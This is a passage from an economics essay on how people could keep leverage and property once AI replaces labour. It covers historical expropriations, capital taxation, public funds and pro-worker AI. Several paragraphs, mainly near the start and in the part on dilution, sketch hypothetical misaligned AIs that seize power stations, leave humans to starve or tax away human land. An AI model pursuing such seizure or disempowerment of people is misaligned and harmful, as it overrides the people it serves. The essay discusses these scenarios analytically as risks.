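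The proposal also needs people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that otherwise, private rights for AIs would create "no human safety". They hope comparative advantage would preserve some human work, but whether it did would depend on what the AIs were short of. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would be better off if it did the work itself, seized the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

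*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of an AI that doesn't care about people. In the model, people's leverage comes from what they supply and from the damage they could do if bargaining failed. Competition among AIs can raise people's share of resources, but the upper limit on that share falls to zero as AIs stop depending on people. This is a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein, but less of one for Assadi, because his AIs respect human property out of fear of other AIs and don't need to buy anything from people.

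### If AIs only serve their owners

All these arguments depend on AIs having goals of their own. An AI that always did what its owner wanted would have no savings to protect and no reason to fear obsolescence. Assadi agreed on AXRP that if such obedience were guaranteed forever, his proposal would do little for human safety. He expects early AIs to be easy to align, meaning easy to give the goals their makers intend, but thinks the values of later AIs will drift.

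If AIs were obedient, the danger to an owner would come from other people. Owners would no longer differ in usefulness, because none of them would work. The founder of an AI company and a pensioner with an index fund would both live off capital, but only the founder might control the systems that ran the economy and guarded property.

Large owners would still have some reason to protect small ones. They hold shares in one another's companies and lend to one another, and the courts that enforce these claims also enforce those of pensioners. Large owners could more easily change what small owners are entitled to than take their property outright. Mark Zuckerberg already controls most of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its shares, so the other shareholders own most of the company but can't direct it. If AI concentrated the economy as much as Carvalho fears, the few people in control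 might no longer need small investors' money, and would then have less reason to offer them good terms.

### Richer but falling behind

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks people could lose their dominant position without anyone breaking a rule. Europe's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, and within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. He expects a similar decline if people begin the AI era owning everything.

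New wealth took forms that landowners didn't understand. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus, but he couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on the same land. Many new firms also paid for their growth out of their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to invest. An index fund has the same weakness today, because it can't buy shares in a young company that doesn't sell any. Even when outsiders own a company, its managers know far more about it.

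Small losses of this kind compound. Suppose people own everything at first. Each time total wealth doubles, existing owners split a fixed share of the new wealth in proportion to what they hold, and AIs that owned nothing before get the rest.

| Existing owners' part of new wealth | People's share after 10 doublings | People's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
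| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 5.6% | 58 times |

In the bottom row, people are 58 times richer and could buy far more of anything AIs make cheaply. But if the price of land rose in line with total wealth, it would be 1,024 times as high, and people could afford only about an eighteenth of the land they once owned. Millidge thinks people might live very well while their share of total wealth shrank towards zero.

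*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that AI could instead freeze today's inequality in place. If AI did the work of entrepreneurs as well as employees, and everyone had equally good AI investment advice, all existing fortunes would grow at the same rate. That could happen if AIs owned nothing, but once they can keep part of what they earn, people's share starts to fall.

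Assadi's remedy for seizure would therefore speed up dilution. He accepts this because he expects AIs to end up with most property whatever people do. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose making AIs legal persons at all. They think doing so would be disastrous, and they discuss loss of control as one of the dangers.

People could lose the property they still held after dilution through taxation. AIs that owned most property and could vote might tax land so heavily that people had to sell it. The tax could apply equally to every owner and still ruin only those whose land earned too little to pay it. AIs with productive land would therefore have no reason to see it as a precedent for taking their own property.

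### Models that take property for granted

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in February 2026 that most economic models of a world with AGI assume secure property rights. He points out that in practice a property right is often just a row in a database that the state chooses to enforce, so a model that assumes secure property also assumes a good deal about who holds power.

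*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights, take all physical capital and reduce people's incomes to zero. It then openly assumes that this doesn't happen and compares policies for sharing the gains. Kulveit accepts narrow models that state their limits, so his complaint applies mainly to people who would cite such a comparison as a forecast. He warns that if a conclusion depends on ten assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which they rarely are. But Assadi's argument also depends on several uncertain premises all being true.

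### Owners whom nobody needed

Many owners in history have lost their property to people who had little use for the owners themselves, though none of these cases involved AIs. In some cases, the owners lost a customary claim or a hereditary income rather than full legal ownership.

| Who lost | Did the takers need them? | Who took from them | What it cost the takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian factory owners and peasants, 1918–21 | Yes | The Bolshevik government | Economic collapse |
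| British landed nobles, from the 1880s | Less and less | Tax collectors, while newer fortunes overtook theirs | Little |
| Japanese samurai, 1876 | Hardly, once the army used conscripts | A government led by former samurai | A short civil war |
| Highland tenants, about 1780–1855 | At first, then much less | Their landlords | Little until the 1880s |
| Cherokees, 1838 | Less than they wanted the land | Georgia and the US government | Heavy spending and distrust |
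| Aboriginal Tasmanians, 1803–1830s | Hardly | British colonists | A costly war |

Assadi's main evidence is Soviet War Communism. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' grain and banned private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell 80 percent, the grain harvest fell 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60 percent of their people. The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison call the years of world war and civil war the deepest economic trauma of Russia's 20th century. The fighting caused part of this damage, so the figures overstate the effect of expropriation.

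Lenin's retreat in 1921 fits Filan's view better than Assadi's. The government again let peasants sell surplus grain and small traders do business, because it needed food and goods. Peasants could farm without the nobles whose estates they had seized in 1917 and 1918, and the government gave those nobles nothing back.

Alexis de Tocqueville thought uselessness had also made French nobles more hated. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he argued that peasants had tolerated heavier dues when lords governed and protected them. By the 18th century royal officials did most of that work, but the lords still collected dues. The revolutionaries abolished the remaining dues without compensation in 1793, but many nobles kept much of their land, which the law treated as ordinary property.

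British nobles suffered mainly from dilution and taxation. The historian William Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, and a much smaller share afterwards. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent in 1949. This supports Millidge, but an important exception is the Duke of Westminster's family, which owned farmland that became central London and is still worth about £10 billion. People who owned something scarce that AIs wanted might do equally well, as long as their ownership was still recognised.

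Japan's samurai were closer to the people in Assadi's future, because most lived on hereditary stipends, which took roughly a third of government revenue. An 1873 law replaced them with conscripts, and in 1876 the government forced them to exchange their stipends for bonds that paid most of them much less (Marius Jansen, *The Making of Modern Japan*, 2000). Samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877 and lost to the conscript army, though the war cost the government most of a year's revenue.

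The men who ended the stipends were mostly samurai themselves. Fear of being next did not stop them, perhaps because they had government posts to live on. They treated the great lords, who were more dangerous and better connected, far more generously. The lords received large bonds, and many pooled them to found a bank.

In the Scottish Highlands, tenants lost their land as landlords' need for them changed. Clan chiefs had once wanted tenants who could fight, and many tenants believed they had a customary right to stay. After the government broke the clans' military power in 1746, chiefs increasingly wanted rent, and sheep farmers paid more of it. On the coasts, landlords still needed workers to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed used in making soap and glass. James Hunter argues in *The Making of the Crofting Community* (1976) that, to keep these workers, landlords backed an 1803 law that made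 emigration more expensive. When kelp prices collapsed in the 1820s, landlords began paying tenants to emigrate, or evicting them.

The evictions didn't weaken landlords' property rights, because the courts had never recognised the tenants' claim. Tenants got legal security only in 1886, after rent strikes and land occupations, and two years after many of them had gained the vote. Political rights protected them after they had stopped being useful to landlords.

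Assadi argues that Cherokee removal was irrational even for those who took the land. Under Thomas Jefferson's policy, the Cherokees adopted intensive farming and the United States acquired the land they no longer needed. Andrew Jackson's government abandoned that approach, which gave other Native nations good reason to distrust American treaties. Removal also provoked resistance, and about 1,500 American soldiers died in the war against the Seminoles in Florida, which lasted from 1835 to 1842.

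But the Cherokees are a bad example for his claim that a shared property system protects the weaker side. They had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, and the richest of them owned plantations and slaves. They won a case in the US Supreme Court in 1832. Georgia gave their land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers forced out most of those who remained. Thousands died. White landowners didn't conclude that their own titles were in danger, because they trusted their race to protect them. Claudio Saunt shows in *Unworthy Republic* (2020) that northern investors even financed speculation in land taken from Native nations in the South.

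Assadi treats Tasmania as the clearest case of rational total expropriation. He says the colonists had no native authorities to negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds disputes this in *Fate of a Free People* (1995), arguing that the last groups at war stopped fighting under a negotiated agreement, which the colonial government then broke. The government sent about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died, though Aboriginal Tasmanians have descendants today. The war also killed more than 200 colonists, by Nicholas Clements's count in *The Black War* (2014). In 1830 the government spent about half its yearly budget sending about 2,200 men across the island to drive out the Aboriginal people, and the men captured two.

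Those who took the land in Georgia and Tasmania therefore paid heavily for it, but other owners did not lose confidence in their titles. Confidence did suffer in Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. According to the historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote, foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The foreigners had no reason to expect the Inquisition to come for them, but they stood to lose the money its victims owed them, whereas few white landowners had money at stake in Cherokee farms.

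## What could constrain capital in labour's place

Owners who stopped needing workers would still need customers, suppliers and permission to build. Some of these needs would restrain them even if no one designed new constraints. But a limit on one owner often benefits another owner and does little for people who have lost their jobs.

### Rivals, suppliers and the state

Competition between employers raised wages in Smith's New York. If employers no longer want workers, owners will still compete for sales, which helps anyone with money to spend. Two AI-run bakeries in the same town will undercut each other until bread costs little more than the flour, power and compute that go into it. The lower price helps someone with a small dividend but not someone with no income. Competition also makes it harder for an owner to keep staff on out of kindness, because a rival who replaces them can charge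 less.

A powerful supplier can take much of a firm's profit or stop supplying it. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice, amid reports that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI would buy Windsurf. This constrained Windsurf's owners and protected Anthropic's position, but it did not protect anyone's job.

Expensive AI can unintentionally protect workers. Jackson and Kanik compare a competitive AI industry with a monopoly. The monopolist charges more, so firms replace fewer people and the wages of replaceable workers fall less. This protection is weak, because the monopolist has to match the price of human labour to sell anything. The economy also produces less under the monopoly. A tax on the monopolist's profits would at first raise too little to compensate the workers who lose, but it would raise enough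 once AI had improved.

States control land, electricity connections and courts. By 2022 data centres used close to a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and from that year the grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. This gave households a more secure supply, and it also helped companies whose data centres were already connected, because new rivals couldn't build nearby. A state could use the same powers on behalf of people without jobs, as long as those people still had some influence over it.

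### Do owners need customers?

Many people think capital can't do without workers because workers buy what it produces. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, from Senator Sanders's office, gives the popular version of this argument, which is that if AI makes most people poorer, they won't be able to afford its products.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas uses an imaginary island to illustrate the problem. Its 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants only ten of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers have no wages to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

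He also gives an example in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20. Output equals the spending that doesn't depend on income, divided by the fraction of each extra dollar that people save.

| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 5% |
| Spending that doesn't depend on income | 38 | 40 |
| Saved from each extra dollar, on average | 38 cents | 76.5 cents |
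| Output | 100 | 52 |

One reply is that owners can invest what they save, and building a robot factory creates demand just as buying fish does. If the example includes investment, keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. Imas thinks that is unrealistic without many more profitable things to build, but he still doubts that AI would shrink the economy. He thinks labour's share would probably fall gradually, governments would respond, and rich people would find new things to want. He gives artificial light as an example of a want that people can satisfy, since its price fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s without a matching rise in use. A commenter replied that use had still risen about 13,000-fold, which does not suggest that people had enough.

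Policy could also prevent a slump. In Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to capitalists, who like to accumulate wealth. This may cause a slump if the central bank does nothing, but if it keeps everyone employed, the economy booms, led at first by investment. Workers' spending eventually rises too, because output grows enough to more than offset their smaller share.

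The central bank would face two difficulties. Automation lowers the real wage at which firms will employ everyone, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise to bring the real wage down. Later, the central bank may need interest rates below zero to offset weak spending by workers. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would help with both. This remedy depends on production still needing people, because a subsidy can't save a job that AI does better for almost nothing.

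*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might replace workers with AI even if they can see that layoffs destroy demand. Suppose an industry has seven firms. A job costs $100 in wages, and AI can do it for $30. People who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their pay from other sources, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Replacing one worker saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales, of which the firm bears only a seventh, or $5.

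Each further job is harder to automate than the last. With one plausible figure for that difficulty, the model gives these results:

| Jobs automated | Average income per original worker | Gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | – |
| 35%, the most profitable rate for the firms together | $75.50 | $6.10 |
| 65%, when each firm decides for itself | $54.50 | $1.60 |

Owners lose most of the gain from automation by competing for it. A monopolist would stop automating at 35 percent, because it would bear all the lost sales. A tax of $30 on each automated job would make the seven firms stop at the same point. A tax on profits would not, because it takes the same fraction of profit however many jobs a firm automates, and neither would a basic income, because it adds the same amount to sales regardless.

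Owners' spending helps only a little in this model. If they spent half their profits on the industry's products, firms would still automate about 61 percent of jobs. But the model covers a single industry and treats money that owners spend elsewhere as lost. In a whole economy, a shoe company's owner who buys a yacht or a data centre adds to another company's sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worse across many industries, since layoffs in one reduce sales in the others, but owners' spending would spread across industries too.

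They say this trap's distinctive sign would be profits falling during mass layoffs, which has not happened on the necessary scale. Stanford's SIEPR describes AI's effects on employment to date as pockets of disruption rather than a "jobs apocalypse".

Even if the demand argument is right, workers would have very little power as customers. An owner who pays someone $100 and gets back $50 in sales has given away $50 worth of goods. That can make sense for owners as a group during a slump, when machines would otherwise stand idle, but a government cheque would create the same sales as a wage. Customers can withhold only money, and in a fully automated economy people without assets would first have to get that money from owners or the state.

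### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital, because ownership is far more unequal than pay. The richest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1 percent. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. People seem to care less about their heirs' wealth than about their own future spending, so a tax on inheritances should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital do.

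The tax would do more economic harm than it does today. By reducing saving, the tax now makes an economy somewhat poorer, but if machines could build more machines without human help, it would slow growth for as long as it lasted.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely first on taxing consumption. A constant tax on spending gives people no reason to spend sooner rather than later, so it doesn't discourage investment. They would shift mainly to taxing capital only once AI systems used a growing share of resources for purposes that involved no human consumption. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the capital of such systems equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent.

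Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would be efficient, but they object that capital would still end up in very few hands. This objection is serious if the aim is to replace workers' leverage as well as their income, because the owners would still control the capital that funded the payments.

A larger difficulty is that capital can move. Owners can't move most equipment across a border, but they can build the next factory in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent a year, the same shift takes less than a year.

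Full automation would also free capital from having to stay near its workers. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Governments' ability to tax capital therefore depends partly on capital's need for labour, but the tax is meant to work after that need has gone. Land can't move, but Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is still a small part of world income.

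Countries could agree to tax capital together. The United States weakened Swiss banking secrecy after 2010 by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers. Trammell and Patel worry that such threats would stop working against a tax haven full of robots, because its economy might outgrow those of the countries making the threats.

Taxes on capital have already proved hard to keep. The number of OECD countries with a yearly tax on personal wealth fell from 12 in 1990 to 4 in 2017. About 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies, but in June 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules. All these countries still needed workers, so workers' leverage was not enough to protect the taxes.

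### Owning a share

Imas would rather spread ownership through a public fund that invests in companies and pays everyone a dividend. He thinks this would support demand without discouraging innovation the way a tax on AI companies might. The fund would still need money to buy the shares.

His main example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue. It was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or over $100,000 per resident. The state draws about 5 percent of its value a year, roughly $5,000 per resident, and now spends most of that on public services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 per resident, the same as the first one in 1982, but after inflation it was worth less than a third as much.

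A fund that people could live on would have to be far larger. Paying every American $20,000 a year at a 5 percent payout would take about $136 trillion, or roughly three-quarters of American households' net worth in 2025. Rapid growth would make that size easier to reach, but mainly if the fund bought its shares before their price rose.

Companies are unlikely to give away shares in their profits voluntarily. In the seven-firm example, a firm that handed its workers an extra dollar of profit would get back about 7 cents in sales.

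A government can change a public fund with a single decision, whereas individual stakes can disappear gradually as people sell them. Imas would ban these sales, because some people would otherwise lose their stakes through bad luck, bad decisions or fraud. The ban would be paternalistic, but in an economy without jobs, someone who sold their stake might never be able to replace it.

Ownership depends less on labour than the other substitutes do, since a share can pay a dividend whether or not its owner could find work. But it depends on property being secure, so if workers' usefulness helps keep property secure, ownership can't fully replace that protection. Owning shares also gives people little bargaining power unless they control how their shares are voted. The proposal to give each citizen a key to some compute would give them more, because they could refuse to activate that compute.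 Refusing would matter only if the keys covered much of the compute that owners needed.

### Rights over AI at work

IPPR proposes giving British workers seats on company boards and rights to information and consultation about AI. It also proposes a levy to pay for "portable benefits" that people keep when they change jobs. Each worker would have a digital wallet to use for things such as training, legal help or union membership.

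The Economic Policy Institute supports AI clauses in union contracts but expects little from national labour policies aimed specifically at AI. It cites software that some employers used in the mid-2010s to automatically reject applicants who had been out of work for six months. Banning the practice would have given some of those applicants jobs at the expense of other unemployed people. A stronger economy with more jobs helped instead. The institute therefore wants governments to strengthen workers' bargaining power in general.

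Its argument is persuasive as long as more spending creates more jobs for people. If firms met extra demand with AI labour, a boom would no longer strengthen workers, and rules about when employers may use AI would matter more.

Both approaches rely on workers' leverage, which AI threatens. A right to be consulted has little force if the employer can ignore the answer without consequence, and a company with no employees has nobody to elect workers' representatives to its board. These rights could still affect how quickly a company stopped employing people. Board representation would also last longer if the law gave the seats to citizens or local residents rather than to employees.

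### Steering the technology

Another approach is to keep labour useful. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare two imaginary aircraft maintenance tools. One tells an untrained person which screws to turn, until a robot can take over. The other helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults and practise on difficult cases. Both might keep planes flying, but only the second makes the mechanic's expertise more valuable.

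They argue that firms underinvest in the second kind of technology partly because it makes workers harder to replace, which keeps employers dependent on them. A manager in conflict with a union may choose automation to weaken it, and even a firm without a union may automate to capture worker rents.

Governments have some ways to change this. American public insurance programmes pay 43 percent of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill, so they could favour tools that help nurses do more. Federal incentives and penalties introduced in 2009 helped spread electronic records from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all within a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues also propose that governments stop taxing firms more heavily for hiring people than for buying software, and give workers some ownership of the expertise that companies use to train AI.

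The economist Gans objects that he doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" means after reading the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. The term is hard to define because, as they acknowledge, a tool that lets a nurse do a doctor's work helps the nurse by exposing the doctor to competition. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions and are too unpredictable for governments to plan. This is a good reason for governments not to pick particular tools, but a weaker reason to keep a tax system that favours software over people.

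The more basic limit is how capable AI becomes. Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is distant and that AI will usually work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. That is easier to believe of aircraft repair than of programming, where some engineers already leave nearly all the coding to AI. In Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), the benefits of steering increase at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but past a certain point they decline and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep labour essential forever, because rising wages would eventually make it profitable to replace people.

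Steering could therefore prolong workers' leverage, perhaps for a long time in hands-on jobs, but would not provide a substitute for that leverage. The value of steering would depend partly on what people did with the extra time.

### Settling terms early

If workers are going to lose leverage as owners stop needing them, they may get better terms by bargaining before that happens. They could use strikes and votes now to win a public fund or a new tax. Korinek and Lockwood also favour acting early, though mainly because nobody knows how AI will develop. They recommend public funds, broad ownership of AI companies and windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits.

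Acting early can also be cheaper for a government. A tenth of a company worth $10 billion costs $1 billion, but if the company's value grows a hundredfold, the same stake costs $100 billion. By then, the government might have less wage income to tax. But some companies it buys into early could fail, so it would do better to buy shares in a broad range of companies.

The US think tank ITIF (2026) argues against changing the tax base now, because labour's share of income would have to fall sharply before tax revenue fell. For example, a government that taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent would collect 21 percent of national income if labour's share were 60 percent. With 2 percent growth over the next year, its revenue would fall only if labour's share dropped below about 56 percent. This is a fair reason not to be alarmed about next year's budget. But if labour's share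 eventually fell to zero, the same rates would collect only 15 percent of national income, while many more people needed support.

If workers gave up their resistance to AI in return for a promised income, the deal would have to last after they had lost their leverage. The poor face the same problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, where they cannot rely on payments once the danger of revolt has passed.

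Later governments can undo even popular promises of this kind. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legal formula for the dividend did not bind the yearly budget. The fund's capital was safer because the state constitution protects it. Alaskans lost part of the dividend even though they still had jobs and votes.

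Owners can also renegotiate limits on their returns. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It removed the cap in October 2025, before any investor had come near it, and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 percent instead. The nonprofit may end up better off, since the company might never have earned enough to reach the cap. But the public lost a claim on the most extreme profits, which the cap was meant to share.

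Early arrangements may still be useful. Alaska's fund and the nonprofit's stake both remain, although the less firmly protected promises gave way. People who bargain early should therefore ask for assets rather than promises of future payments, preferably assets that powerful people also hold. If a public fund owned the same class of shares as a company's founders, the company could not stop the fund's dividends without also stopping the founders'.
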